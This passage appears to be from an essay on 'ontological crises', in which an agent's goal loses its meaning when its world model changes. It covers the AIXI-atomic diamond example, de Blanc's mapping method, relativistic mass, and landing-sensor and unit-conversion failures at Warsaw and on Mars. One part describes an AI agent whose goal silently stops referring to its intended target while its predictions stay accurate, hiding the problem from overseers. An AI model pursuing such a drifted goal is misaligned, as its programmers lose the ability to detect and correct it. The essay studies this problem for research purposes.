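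Giving the agent better hypotheses is not enough to fix this. Suppose a more open-minded version can represent quantum universes and gives them a probability of 99.9%, leaving 0.1% for the atom-built computer. Its utility function still returns zero for any universe without type-6 atoms. If the atom-built computer exists, one action would add 10 units of diamond to the outer universe and another would add 20. Their expected values are 0.01 and 0.02, so the agent chooses the second, just as it would if it thought quantum universes were impossible. The amount of ordinary diamond each action produces makes no difference. Arbital describes both agents as caring only about diamonds made of fundamental carbon.

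Programmers today wouldn't make this mistake, but we have known about quantum fields for less than a century and something else may underlie them. A similar problem is also likely to arise well before anyone discovers new physics. A realistic agent can't model everything atom by atom, and it will revise its representations to save computing power. If it starts storing a crystal as a repeating pattern and a size, its model will no longer contain a list of type-6 atoms to count, even though its theory of physics hasn't changed.

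### Re-attaching the goal

Yudkowsky calls the missing step utility rebinding. We want the agent to replace "type-6 atom" with "nucleus containing six protons" and keep pursuing the same goal, but he knows of no general formula for this. One hope is that agents will have maps of the world with several levels. "Diamond" would first refer to a high-level concept, the hard sparkly stuff, and the agent would update the definition as it learned what that stuff is made of. Nobody had a formal theory of such maps when Yudkowsky wrote.

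Even a good formula would have to handle carbon-14. Most carbon is carbon-12, which has six protons and six neutrons. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons, so it is heavier, but it forms the same chemical bonds. The old model had no neutrons, so the definition of diamond doesn't specify whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. "Amount" also becomes ambiguous. In the old model, all carbon atoms weighed the same, so counting them and weighing them ranked any two diamonds in the same order. But a kilogram of carbon-14 diamond contains about 14% fewer atoms than a kilogram of carbon-12 diamond.

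Chemists faced this question in the twentieth century. Dalton and Mendeleev had told elements apart by atomic weight. After the discovery of isotopes, which are forms of an element with different weights, chemists used nuclear charge instead, which made all the isotopes of carbon one element. This choice suits chemistry because charge governs how atoms bond, but it may not suit everyone who wants diamonds. Someone who wants them to last might object that carbon-14 slowly decays into nitrogen.

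The answer may seem arbitrary for diamonds, so LessWrong compares the question to whether a chimpanzee is a person, meaning something we should care about a lot. People who have met only humans and rocks can value persons without facing that question. Once they describe minds by brain regions and abilities, any rule for which combinations count as a person will include or exclude chimpanzees. Rebinding a goal can therefore require a value judgement even when all the facts are known.

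Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes a default rule for people in this position: if X turns out to consist of Y, value Y as you valued X. Somebody who valued warmth for its own sake should go on valuing it after learning that heat is the disordered motion of particles. The rule works less well if that person had lumped together the heat of fires and the heat of chili peppers, which have no common Y. The article also concedes that consistency alone doesn't support the rule, since an agent that stops caring about warmth is also consistent. Yudkowsky instead defends the rule by appealing to what confused humans would prefer on reflection. That may persuade a human, but a program like AIXI-atomic has no such intuitions.

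Yudkowsky's tentative research ideas raise the same question. A program could search the agent's current model for things with the right structure, such as six electrons, six protons and six neutrons, bound to four similar things, but this pattern excludes carbon-14. The goal could instead refer to whatever causes pictures of diamonds, but those causes include the light, the diamond and the geological pressure that formed it. The agent could also ask its programmers, but it would have to find them first, and if its definition of a programmer mentions carbon atoms, the same shift in physics may prevent it from doing so.

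One commenter on the Arbital article blamed the whole problem on the toy example. The commenter argued that everybody already agrees it is a dead end to write down a model of the world and point to diamond in it. If an agent instead learns what "programmer" means from experience, its beliefs about what the word refers to will probably adjust along with its beliefs about physics. This is a good argument against hand-coded goals, and Yudkowsky himself concludes that one should avoid them. But learning doesn't settle the carbon-14 question, because examples collected before anyone knew about neutrons don't contain the answer.

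### A precise quantity with three successors

Perhaps the concept of carbon was never precise enough, since chemists could name carbon long before they knew what it was. That explanation is harder to apply to mass, which is a number in the exact equations of Newtonian mechanics. Yet Armstrong remarks that special relativity splinters the Newtonian notion of total rest mass. He doesn't work out the example, but the calculation is short.

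Two bodies, each with a rest mass of 1 kg, move towards each other, each at 0.6 of the speed of light, c. Newtonian mechanics gives a total mass of 1 + 1 = 2 kg, whatever the speeds. In special relativity, a body's energy E, momentum p and rest mass m obey

(mc²)² = E² − (pc)²

and a moving body's energy is γmc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). At 0.6c, γ = 1/√0.64 = 1.25. In units where c = 1, each body has an energy of 1.25 and a momentum of 1.25 × 0.6 = 0.75. The equation then gives a rest mass of √(1.5625 − 0.5625) = 1 kg for each, as it should, and the two rest masses add up to 2 kg.

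The pair's total energy is 2.5, and its total momentum is zero because the bodies are moving in opposite directions. The same equation therefore gives the pair a rest mass of √(2.5² − 0²) = 2.5 kg, of which half a kilogram is kinetic energy.

A third candidate is relativistic mass, γm, which grows with speed and here also adds up to 2.5 kg. But the total depends on the observer. An observer travelling with one of the bodies sees the other approach at about 0.88c, where γ = 2.125, and gets a total of 3.125 kg. The table compares the candidates, and its last column assumes that the bodies collide and stick together with no energy escaping.

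| Total mass in kg | Original observer | Observer on one body | After the collision, original observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newtonian mass | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum of the rest masses | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Rest mass of the whole system | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Sum of the relativistic masses | 2.5 | 3.125 | 2.5 |

Newtonian total mass was the sum of the parts' masses, was the same for all observers, and never changed in an isolated system. Each of its successors keeps only two of these properties. The sum of the rest masses isn't conserved, the rest mass of the system isn't the sum of its parts' rest masses, and relativistic mass isn't the same for all observers. At everyday speeds the differences are too small to notice. For two 1 kg bodies approaching each other at 300 metres per second each, the sum of the rest masses and the rest mass of the system differ by about a billionth of a gram.

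Physicists have disagreed about what to call mass. According to the physicist Okun, Einstein wavered until 1921 between two forms of his famous equation, one relating mass to the energy of a body at rest and the other to total energy. Okun also notes that Newton's definition of mass as quantity of matter is no longer valid. Khrapko's *What is mass?* (2001) reports that teachers and specialists still disagreed about whether mass depends on speed, is additive and is conserved, and it argues for relativistic mass. Most physicists now use "mass" for rest mass, but this convention still leaves two possible meanings of total mass.

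The Newtonians may not have specifically meant either rest mass or relativistic mass. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Hartry Field argued in 1973 that their word "mass" partially refers to both, and that no fact settles which one they meant. If he is right, even the most careful Newtonian could not have specified the intended one.

The choice would affect what a machine does. Suppose someone tells it to increase the total mass of the gas in a sealed tank. If the goal is the sum of the molecules' rest masses, the machine has to add gas or change the molecules. If the goal is the rest mass of the whole system, heating the tank is enough. A programmer who had written "add up the masses of the parts" would get the first reading, because that formula still makes sense in the new theory.

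### De Blanc's map between models

If a formula written for one model doesn't specify how to apply it in the next, perhaps a general procedure can. De Blanc (2011) proposes one in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* for small models with a finite number of states. His agent can't see which state it is in. At each step it takes an action, the state changes with some probability, and the agent receives a signal that depends on the new state. The old and new models must have the same possible actions and signals.

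The utility function U scores the states of the old model, O₀. De Blanc looks for a map φ that takes each state of the new model, O₁, to a probability distribution over states of O₀. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it maps to, weighted by probability. A second map, φ⁻¹, goes from old states to new ones, though it needn't be an exact inverse of φ.

The maps should let each model stand in for the other. To predict what an action x does in the new model, translate the state into the old model, apply x there, and translate the result back. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly, and the same should hold in the other direction. The two models should also predict similar signals. Let T₀(x) and T₁(x) be the tables of transition probabilities for action x, and let A₀ and A₁ be the tables of signal probabilities. De Blanc chooses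 φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise

Σₓ D(T₁(x) ‖ φ⁻¹T₀(x)φ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀(x) ‖ φT₁(x)φ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

where products apply from right to left. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, summed over the columns of the tables. It is zero when the two match exactly. (The signal terms here follow de Blanc's description in words. His printed formula has an extra map in each, which makes the sizes of the tables incompatible.)

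De Blanc's example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. He ran a simple hill-climbing search ten times from random starting points, found several local optima, and kept the best. The first three columns below describe his result, and the last applies the same map to a different goal, standing in the third of the four cells.

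| Cell in the new model | Old cell it maps to | Utility for "right end" | Utility for "third cell" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

For the original goal, the method gives the answer most people would give. De Blanc grants that one could, with some stretching, also argue for the fourth cell, since the corridor is longer than the agent expected. He also observes that translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers it. This holds at the ends of the new corridor, but its middle cell maps back to itself only about 28% of the time.

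The other goal is harder to translate. In the old corridor, the third cell was both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. In the new corridor those are two different cells. The map gives full value to the cell next to the right end and half value to the middle one. That may be what the programmer wanted, but the map can't take the programmer's intentions into account, because by design it depends only on the structure of the two models. If the programmer had wanted the agent two steps from a door at the left end, the map would send it to the wrong place.

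De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, defined only for a certain class of models, and too slow for large ones. He leaves open what to do when the agent's sensors or motors change, when the two models use time steps of different lengths, or when a model is continuous. He also wants to know how humans reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes. The problem he opens with remains unsolved, in which an agent has to keep a region at a set temperature and then learns quantum physics.

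The procedure also returns a best map even if every map is bad, and de Blanc gives no threshold for rejecting one. The theorem on natural latents at least gives conditions under which a concept is sure to carry over, but Wentworth and Lorell note that a given set of observations may have no natural latent. Their theorem also wouldn't apply to the corridor, because the two models disagree about what the agent will see after three steps from the left end.

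### Agents that never leave their ontology

De Blanc assumes that the agent moves to a new model and carries its goal over. In October 2011, Armstrong posted a short classification of what could happen when such a move goes wrong. A reader replied that the agents he had in mind would never make the move. If the programmers write both the prior (the probabilities the agent starts with) and the utility function in one ontology, the agent cannot abandon it. Either the agent becomes more and more confused, or, if the prior is rich enough, it models its observations using the parts of the original ontology. In both cases the utility function applies unchanged.

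AIXI-atomic is the second kind of agent, since it rebuilds quantum physics out of atoms. To illustrate the first kind with the corridor, suppose the agent's prior contains only the four-cell corridor, with a fixed 1% chance that any move fails. The real corridor has five cells, so walking from the left end to the right end takes four moves instead of three. The agent concludes that one move failed. Under its own model, a trip of exactly four moves has a probability of about 2.9%, and ten in a row have a probability below one in a quadrillion. The agent still believes there are four cells, because its prior contains no alternative.

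If its goal is the right end, it still succeeds, because it can see when it gets there. If its goal is the third cell, where it stops depends on where it started. It moves two steps right from the left end and stops in the middle cell, but moves only one step left from the right end and stops in the fourth. Both times it is at least 98% sure that it is in the third cell, and it sees nothing there to suggest otherwise.

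The reply is correct in one sense. Splintering requires a new world model, and this agent never acquires one. "Third cell" and "type-6 atom" keep exactly the meaning they had inside its model, so the goal survives on the narrow reading of the question. But two cells in the real corridor still fit the description, and no one chose which of them the agent ends up in. This is a grounding failure, and the reader who made the reply conceded that a utility function that humans designed may no longer correspond to reality in the way they intended.

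QACI has the same structure, because its formula draws both its hypotheses and its scores from one fixed list of computable universes. Confusion is probably the better outcome for people trying to oversee such an agent, because an agent that keeps seeing things it considers nearly impossible gives its programmers a sign that something is wrong. AIXI-atomic gives no such sign, because the atom-built computer in its model simulates quantum physics correctly. Its predictions would be as good as those of an agent that understood what diamonds consist of, so testing them would not show that its goal no longer refers to diamonds.

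## What counts as "on the ground": landing sensors at Warsaw and on Mars

AIXI-atomic is imaginary, but engineers face a small version of its problem whenever a machine must determine from its sensors whether it has landed. No sensor detects landing directly, so designers have to choose which readings from switches, magnets and wheel-speed counters will count as "on the ground". In 1993 an airliner at Warsaw ran along the runway for nine seconds without producing the chosen readings, and in 1999 a spacecraft probably produced them too early, while it was still in the air above Mars.

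### Nine seconds at Warsaw

Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 carrying 70 people from Frankfurt, reached Warsaw on 14 September 1993 as a weather front was crossing the airport. The crew of an earlier aircraft had reported wind shear, an abrupt change in the wind along the flight path. The Lufthansa pilots therefore flew about 20 knots (37 km/h) faster than normal, as their airline's manual allowed. They landed with the right wing slightly low to counter a crosswind, but by then the wind was largely behind them.

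In the *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), Poland's Main Commission for aircraft accidents reconstructed the landing from the flight recorder:

| Seconds after first contact | Distance from start of runway | Ground speed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 m | 170 knots | Right main gear down |
| 3 | 1,028 m | 164 knots | Nose gear down |
| 4 to 5 | 1,113 to 1,197 m | 164 to 162 knots | Crew select full reverse thrust |
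| 9 | 1,525 m | 154 knots | Left main gear down |
| 11 | 1,680 m | 148 knots | Spoilers fully extended |
| 14 | 1,900 m | 132 knots | Full reverse thrust |
| 31 | 2,800 m | 72 knots | End of runway |

The pilot had tried the wheel brakes straight after the first contact and, when nothing happened, asked his colleague to help. The brakes began to work about 13 seconds after that contact, too late for the aircraft to stop on the runway. It hit an embankment 90 metres beyond the end and caught fire. The captain in the right-hand seat, who was checking the other pilot's flying, died in the impact, and a passenger died in the smoke.

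An A320 has three main ways of slowing down after landing. Spoilers are panels on the wings that destroy lift, which puts the aircraft's weight on its wheels. Thrust reversers turn the engine exhaust forwards. The third is the wheel brakes. Each had its own condition:

- Spoilers extend, if the crew have selected them, when the shock-absorbing struts of both main landing gears are compressed, or when the wheels at both main gears turn faster than 72 knots.
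- Reversers deploy, if the crew have selected them, when both main struts are compressed.
- Wheel brakes work when the wheels at both main gears turn faster than 0.8 of a reference speed that the brake computer calculates.

It takes a load of at least 6,300 kg to compress one strut. Write C for a compressed strut and W for a wheel speed above 72 knots, with ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or". Once the crew have made their selection, the first two conditions are

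spoilers: (C_left ∧ C_right) ∨ (W_left ∧ W_right)

reversers: C_left ∧ C_right

The condition for the brakes is less certain. Elsewhere in the report, the investigators write that the brakes depended on a wheel speed of 72 knots, and they don't reconcile the two accounts.

The crew could not override the locks on the spoilers and reversers, even in an emergency. The locks guard against a real danger, despite what happened at Warsaw. In May 1991 a reverser on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 deployed while the aircraft was climbing over Thailand, and all 223 people on board died.

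### The assumption that failed

The reversers fit the pattern that Jackson and Zave used for the zoo turnstile:

- Requirement: when the crew select reverse thrust, the reversers deploy if and only if the aircraft is on the ground.
- Specification: when the crew select reverse thrust, the reversers deploy if and only if both main struts are compressed.
- Domain assumption: the aircraft is on the ground if and only if both main struts are compressed.

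The specification and the domain assumption together entail the requirement. The domain assumption consists of two claims, and only one was false that day. For nine seconds, it was false that an aircraft on the ground has both struts compressed. The converse, that an aircraft with both struts compressed is on the ground, held throughout, and this is the claim needed to prevent deployment in flight.

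Speed was one reason. The aircraft weighed about 58,900 kg, and the two struts needed a combined load of 12,600 kg to compress, so the wings had to stop carrying at least a fifth of the weight. The aircraft first touched down at an airspeed of 151.5 knots. The investigators would have expected about 130, and they thought its weight could not compress both struts until the aircraft had slowed to 136. Lift grows with the square of airspeed, so with the wings at the same angle to the air, there is 24% more lift at 151.5 knots than at 136.

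One switch closed much earlier than the other because the aircraft landed banked 3.2 degrees to the right, hard enough to compress the right strut but not the left. The Main Commission thought this contact misled the crew into believing both gears were down. It also noted that without the bank, even the first switch would have closed considerably further along the runway.

The tailwind did not affect lift at a given airspeed, but it carried the aircraft over the ground about 18 knots faster. In the nine seconds, the aircraft used up 755 metres, more than a quarter of the runway, and the tailwind accounts for about 80 of those metres. Wheel speed could also have released the spoilers, but the wheels didn't spin up properly because they were skimming over standing water with little weight pressing them down.

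All this assumes that the aircraft was on the ground during the nine seconds, which depends on what "on the ground" means. The left gear's recorded touchdown time comes from the same kind of switch that held back the reversers. It marks when the strut was compressed far enough, which may be later than when the tyres met the runway. The aircraft was within a degree of level for most of the nine seconds, so the left tyres may well have been touching the runway lightly. *An Example of Why-Because Analysis*, a later textbook chapter on the accident, describes the contact as too light to compress the left strut sufficiently.

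The pilots' manual did not make this distinction. *Analysis of a Technical Description of the Airbus A320 Braking System* (Ladkin, 1995) quotes the manual's rule that the spoilers extend "At MLG touch down", where MLG stands for main landing gear. Pilots would naturally take touchdown to mean the moment the tyres meet the runway, but the aircraft's computers used the compression of both struts. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist, wanted crews to have a description as exact as an engineer's, and he began translating the manual's account into diagrams with a precise logical meaning to show that this was practical.

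The logic behaved as its designers had specified, though nobody had proved it correct by formal methods. According to Ladkin, the certification standard required no mathematical verification of flight-control software and accepted practical demonstration instead.

Software engineering courses often use the accident to teach the difference between a requirement and a specification, but a common version gets the logic wrong. In the lecture slides *Software Requirements Specification & Analysis* (Atlee, Berry and colleagues, 2020), the system enables reverse thrust if and only if it detects pulses from the wheels. The domain assumptions are that the wheels produce pulses exactly when they turn, and that they turn exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway. On this account, the reversers stay locked when the wheels skid on water instead of turning.

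The slides' pattern of reasoning is right, but they use the wrong sensor. The A320's reversers would have stayed locked until both struts were compressed, even if every wheel had been spinning at full speed. A better-drained runway might have released the spoilers, and the loss of lift might then have compressed the struts, but this route is less direct than the one on the slides. An engineer who relied on the slides would look for a fault in how the wheels grip the runway, when the condition that failed was strut compression, which depends on how much weight the wings are still carrying.

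### The other causes

The Main Commission blamed the accident mainly on the crew's incorrect decisions and actions after they learned of the wind shear, rather than on the logic. It listed the aircraft's design as a secondary factor that had affected those actions, along with a manual that had too little information about how extra speed lengthens a landing.

The investigators had plenty of evidence against the crew. The tailwind at touchdown was about 18 knots, above the limit of 10. The pilots could have seen this from the wind display or from the gap between their airspeed and ground speed, and they had discussed the changing wind. They had switched off their weather radar, though the crew that landed before them had seen the front on theirs. They kept engine power on until the aircraft was 6 feet above the runway, which made them land further along it. They could still have abandoned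 the landing.

Other people had made the crew's task harder. The tower's wind data was delayed. Lufthansa told pilots in its manual to keep the extra speed until just before touchdown, while Airbus allowed only 15 extra knots and warned against carrying the excess to touchdown. Three of the four main tyres were badly worn. In the last 180 metres the aircraft slid on water and its deceleration fell by about 30%. The investigators calculated that without that drop it would have left the runway at 65 knots instead of 72.

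Höhl and Ladkin (1997) reanalysed the report using a stricter test, based on the philosopher David Lewis's account of causation. One event or condition is a causal factor in another if, in the nearest possible world without the first, the second wouldn't have happened either. They traced the accident back to 16 sources, three of which they marked as doubtful. These include the design of the braking logic and how the crew expected it to behave. Two others, the embankment and the condition of the runway surface, appear in the body of the report but not among its official causes. They call this omission a mistake in reasoning. They argue that with a clear area beyond the runway, the overrun might have been an incident rather than an accident.

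The recorded figures allow a rough version of the same test. From the left gear's recorded touchdown to the end of the runway, the aircraft slowed at an average of 1.9 metres per second squared. If it had slowed at that rate from the first contact, at 170 knots, it would have needed about 1,990 metres to stop and had 2,030. If the logic had stayed the same but there had been no tailwind, the left switch would have closed at a ground speed of 136 knots instead of 154, and the aircraft would have needed about 1,270 metres and had about 1,360. Either change might have kept it on the runway, though only just. These sums assume that the brakes and reversers would have worked equally well in both cases, which is optimistic when the wings are still carrying much of the weight. They still suggest that the software was one cause of the overrun but not the only one.

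Ladkin (1996) reports a dispute over whether to call the logic a design fault. Peter Mellor, who worked on software safety at City University in London, counted any undesirable behaviour of a system as a design fault. Clive Leyman, a chief engineer at British Aerospace who had worked on the A320's landing gear, disagreed. He argued that users must operate a system reasonably and that designers can't allow for every departure from an aircraft's limits. He found that lift made it impossible to compress the switches at the approach speeds the crew used, and that the aircraft would probably have left the runway even without skidding on water. But he also found that the landing distances were much longer than the procedures manual would have led the crew to expect, which makes it harder to blame only the crew.

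According to Leyman, engineers modified the A320's landing gear and braking system 18 months to two years before the Warsaw accident, and nobody had regarded the modifications as a safety matter. Mellor pointed out that engineers could relax the strut condition either by changing the software or by fitting switches that close under a lighter load. Since the second fix leaves the software unchanged, "software fault" is a slightly odd name for the problem.

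### A touchdown signal 1,500 metres up

Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999. It stopped transmitting before entering the atmosphere, as planned, and was never heard from again. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission for NASA, appointed a review board, which concluded in JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) that the descent engines had probably shut down too early. The board saw "little doubt" about this, though it had no data from the descent to confirm it. SpaceNews' *Testimony before the House Science Committee* lists other failures that the board considered plausible, including a loss of control and ground too rough for the lander's design.

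The lander had three legs, each with a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the surface. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and counted two successive readings of contact from any one leg as touchdown. The second reading was meant to filter out momentary false signals.

The legs unfolded about 1,500 metres up, while the lander was hanging from its parachute, and the jolt could set off a sensor. In JPL's tests the false signal lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds. A signal shorter than 10 milliseconds could never produce two successive readings, one of 20 or more always would, and one in between might, depending on when the readings were taken. The board also considered two tests on the legs of a similar lander, in a chamber that imitated the temperatures on Mars. The longest signals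 were 26.5 milliseconds in one test and 25 in the other. Since a signal from one leg was enough to stop the engines, either would have caused a premature shutdown.

The software was not supposed to act on the sensors until the lander's radar measured a height of 40 metres. But it began reading them much earlier, and it stored the result in a flag. From 40 metres down, it would stop the engines if the flag was true and the sensor was healthy. This is what the board thinks happened in at least one leg:

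| Moment | Sensor reads contact? | Stored flag | Engine shutdown allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the legs unfold | No | False | No |
| Legs unfold, about 1,500 m | Yes, for a few hundredths of a second | True | No |
| About a minute later, above 40 m | No | True | No |
| At 40 m | No | True | Yes, so the engines stop |

The programmers had included a check for faulty sensors, but it didn't catch this error. At 40 metres the software rejected any sensor that was reading contact, on the assumption that it was stuck. The false signal had ended a minute earlier, so the sensor passed the check while the flag still held its earlier false reading. The lander was falling at about 13 metres per second when its engines stopped, and it would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second, or 50 miles per hour.

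A written requirement should have prevented this. The system requirements ruled out any use of the sensor data above 12 metres, a height the engineers later changed to 40. The engineers wrote this rule to guard against faulty sensors and false signals, but they didn't write down the reason. They also asked for the readings to start before the lander entered the atmosphere, to keep the processor load constant, because sudden changes had caused trouble on other missions. When they copied the requirements into the software specification, they left out the height rule and kept the early start. The resulting code arguably met every sentence of that specification, including the one calling for two consecutive readings from a good sensor.

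The project had several chances to notice the problem. A test on 16 June 1997 showed the false signal. Two weeks later the software team reviewed the touchdown code without considering it, and the engineer responsible for the sensors was not there. In June 1998 the team unfolded the legs with the code running, but the sensors were wired wrongly because of a mistake in a drawing, so the test did not reveal the false signal. Technicians corrected the wiring and checked the sensors by pushing up on the footpads, but nobody unfolded the legs again. After the loss of Mars Climate Orbiter, JPL set up a team of more than 50 experts, who listed a premature touchdown signal as a possible failure but were reassured by the description of the software they got from Lockheed Martin, which built the lander.

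The fault was discovered by accident after the loss. An engineer testing the next lander pressed the touchdown-simulation button too early. The engineer realised the mistake and let go, but the engines in the test later shut down anyway.

### Which features came apart

In an ordinary landing, the tyres touch, the wheels spin up, the wings lose their lift and the struts compress in quick succession, so designers can use any of these events to define "on the ground" without having to think about the differences. At Warsaw, the aircraft landed at 770 metres if the definition requires one main strut to be compressed, and at 1,525 metres if it requires both. If the wheels must turn at 72 knots, it landed about four seconds after that, near 1,830 metres, by the report's second account of the brakes. The three definitions are all reasonable and agree closely in good weather, but that day, as with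 the red cubes and blue eggs, they gave different answers, more than a kilometre apart.

On Mars, two meanings of a single stored value diverged: "this sensor has registered contact since we began reading it" and "this sensor is registering contact now." Both are false for a lander in flight and true for one that has landed. They also agree when a sensor is stuck, the fault the engineers had tested for. But after a brief signal stops, the first is true and the second is false.

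Both cases are splintering at the mild end of Armstrong's continuum. No one discovered new physics, and the old description of the world was still adequate for everything except what counted as "on the ground". In the Mars case, some people on the project had the better world model before launch, because their own tests had shown what the sensors did when the legs unfolded, but the software team didn't have it.

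Nobody doubts that a lander 40 metres up is still in the air, so the Martian flag was a bad proxy for a clear concept, like the attainable-utility measure that stayed flat while the agent gained power. At Warsaw the concept itself was unclear, because an aircraft with its tyres on the runway and its wings still carrying most of its weight is on the ground for some purposes and flying for others. The best time to start treating it as landed differs even between spoilers and reversers. Spoilers are most useful before the struts compress, because they remove the lift that keeps the struts extended. There is more reason to wait with reversers, because deploying them in flight can be fatal.

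Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If one compressed strut had been enough at Warsaw, the reversers could have deployed as soon as the crew selected them, but they could also have deployed on an aircraft that touched one wheel down and bounced back into the air. On Mars, the engineers could have required more successive readings. A false signal of 33 milliseconds can produce at most four readings, so requiring five would have filtered it out. But the fifth reading can come as late as 50 milliseconds after a real touchdown, and the engines had to stop within that time. For the next lander, the programmers kept the count at two and added a line that sets the flag back to false each time the software reads the sensor.

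## The right number in the wrong unit: Mars Climate Orbiter

Ten weeks before Mars Polar Lander reached Mars, NASA lost Mars Climate Orbiter, a weather satellite that was also going to relay the lander's signals to Earth. One program had written a force in pounds, and another had read it in newtons. Both units have undisputed definitions, unlike "on the ground", which turned out to have several meanings at Warsaw.

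### From the thrusters to the navigators

The orbiter kept itself pointing the right way with reaction wheels, which are motor-driven flywheels. Sunlight pressing on its single, off-centre solar array gradually built up momentum in the wheels, and the spacecraft had to fire small thrusters to remove it. Each firing also pushed the orbiter slightly off its path, so the navigators at JPL needed to know how big each push was. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) describes how they got this information:

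1. The spacecraft sent data about each firing to Earth.
2. A program on the ground, SM_FORCES (for "small forces"), used the data to calculate the impulse, which is force multiplied by time.
3. SM_FORCES wrote the result to the Angular Momentum Desaturation file.
4. The navigation software read the file and adjusted its estimate of the trajectory.

The Software Interface Specification set the file's format and required impulse in newton-seconds, but SM_FORCES wrote it in pound-seconds. A pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software underestimated every push by that factor. The spacecraft's own computer did the same calculation correctly in metric units.

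### One firing, two readings

According to JPL, each of the small thrusters produced 0.2 pounds of force (0.9 newtons), and the orbiter weighed 629 kg at launch. Suppose one thruster fires for ten seconds. The impulse is 0.2 × 10 = 2 pound-seconds, so the program writes "2" in the file. The change in velocity, in metres per second, is the impulse in newton-seconds divided by the mass in kilograms.

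| | What the thruster did | What the navigation software calculated |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the file | 2 | 2 |
| Impulse | 8.9 newton-seconds | 2 newton-seconds |
| Change in velocity | 14.1 mm per second | 3.2 mm per second |
| Drift after 100 days, ignoring gravity | 122 km | 27 km |

The difference is 95 km from a single push too weak for a passenger to notice.

Both programs calculated correctly. Two pound-seconds is the right impulse for this firing, and 3.2 mm per second is the right change in velocity for an impulse of two newton-seconds. The numbers in the file were also consistent with each other, because a spacecraft with thrusters 4.45 times weaker would have produced the same file in the correct unit. The navigators were in effect tracking that weaker spacecraft. The only mistake was about which unit the numbers were in, and only observations of the real orbiter could reveal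 it.

The figures were too small, because any given impulse is a smaller number in pound-seconds than in newton-seconds. NASA's *Lost In Translation* (2009), a case study for safety training, mistakenly describes the use of pounds as increasing the figures by a factor of 4.45.

### What the navigators saw

The thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected. Engineers had planned to turn the orbiter around once a day so that the effects of sunlight on its lopsided array would cancel out, but they later decided this was unnecessary and didn't tell the navigators.

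For the first four months of the flight, formatting errors made the files unusable. The navigators relied instead on emails from the contractor, Lockheed Martin, that told them when the thrusters were firing, and they estimated the effects themselves. They began using the corrected files in April 1999, and within a week it was clear that the files understated the pushes.

Finding out why was difficult because the navigators measured the orbiter's speed from the Doppler shift of its radio signal, which shows only motion towards or away from Earth. Most of the thrust was at right angles to both that line and the flight path, and it was pushing the orbiter towards a lower pass over Mars. The navigators compared three estimates of the trajectory, one from Doppler data, one from distance measurements and one from both. The Doppler-only estimate consistently put the orbiter closer to the planet,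 but nobody resolved the disagreement. The spacecraft was also transmitting its own, correct figures for the changes in velocity, but the navigators didn't learn this until long after launch. The investigators thought an early comparison of these figures with the tracking data might have exposed the error.

The last planned course correction, on 15 September, was supposed to bring the orbiter to within 226 km of the surface at its closest approach. The estimates then fell:

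| Estimate | Closest approach |
|---|---|
| Plan for the final correction | 226 km |
| During the following week | 150 to 170 km |
| About an hour before the orbiter fired its main engine | As low as 110 km |
| Reconstruction after the loss, with the units corrected | 57 km |

The investigators put the lowest survivable altitude at 80 km, so even the last estimate before arrival seemed to leave a margin of 30 km. The team discussed an emergency manoeuvre to raise the orbiter's path but had not tested or prepared one, and the automatic sequence for entering orbit left no time for it. A change of plan might also have delayed the orbiter in starting to relay signals for the lander. On 23 September the orbiter's signal disappeared behind Mars 49 seconds earlier than predicted and never returned. Four days later the navigators consulted the spacecraft engineers about the discrepancies, and two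 days after that the factor of 4.45 was discovered.

Accounts differ on why that conversation did not take place in April. The investigators found that the navigators had relied on email instead of JPL's formal procedure for reporting anomalies, and had not communicated their concerns effectively. In a second report, which NASA published in March 2000, they added that nobody had filed an anomaly report about the faulty module. An article in The Space Review instead blames managers for refusing to act until the navigators could "prove the probe was off course". Both accounts may be true. If managers did demand proof, the navigators would have had difficulty providing it, because their instruments could barely detect the force in question.

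### The fuel for Flight 143

The orbiter's engineers had a document stating the correct unit, but in the "Gimli Glider" incident, someone gave a wrong number aloud and several others used it in good faith. On 23 July 1983, Air Canada Flight 143, a Boeing 767, was about to leave Montreal for Edmonton, with a stop in Ottawa. Its fuel gauges were blank, so the crew and mechanics had to work out the fuel load by hand.

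The 767 was new to Air Canada. Its gauges and load calculations used kilograms, while most of the airline's other aircraft still used pounds and the fuel trucks delivered litres. Lockwood (1985) reconstructs the arithmetic in *Final Report of the Board of Inquiry*. Mechanics measured the depth of fuel with sticks under the wings, which corresponded to 7,682 litres on the charts. To convert litres to kilograms, the first officer asked the fueller for the "specific gravity" and was given 1.77. A litre of jet fuel weighs 1.77 pounds, or about 0.8 kilograms.

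| | As worked out in Montreal | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel already on board | 7,682 × 1.77 = 13,597 "kg" | 7,682 × 1.77 ÷ 2.2 = 6,180 kg |
| Fuel to add, to reach 22,300 kg | 8,703 "kg" | 16,120 kg |
| The same in litres | 8,703 ÷ 1.77 ≈ 4,900 | 16,120 × 2.2 ÷ 1.77 ≈ 20,000 |

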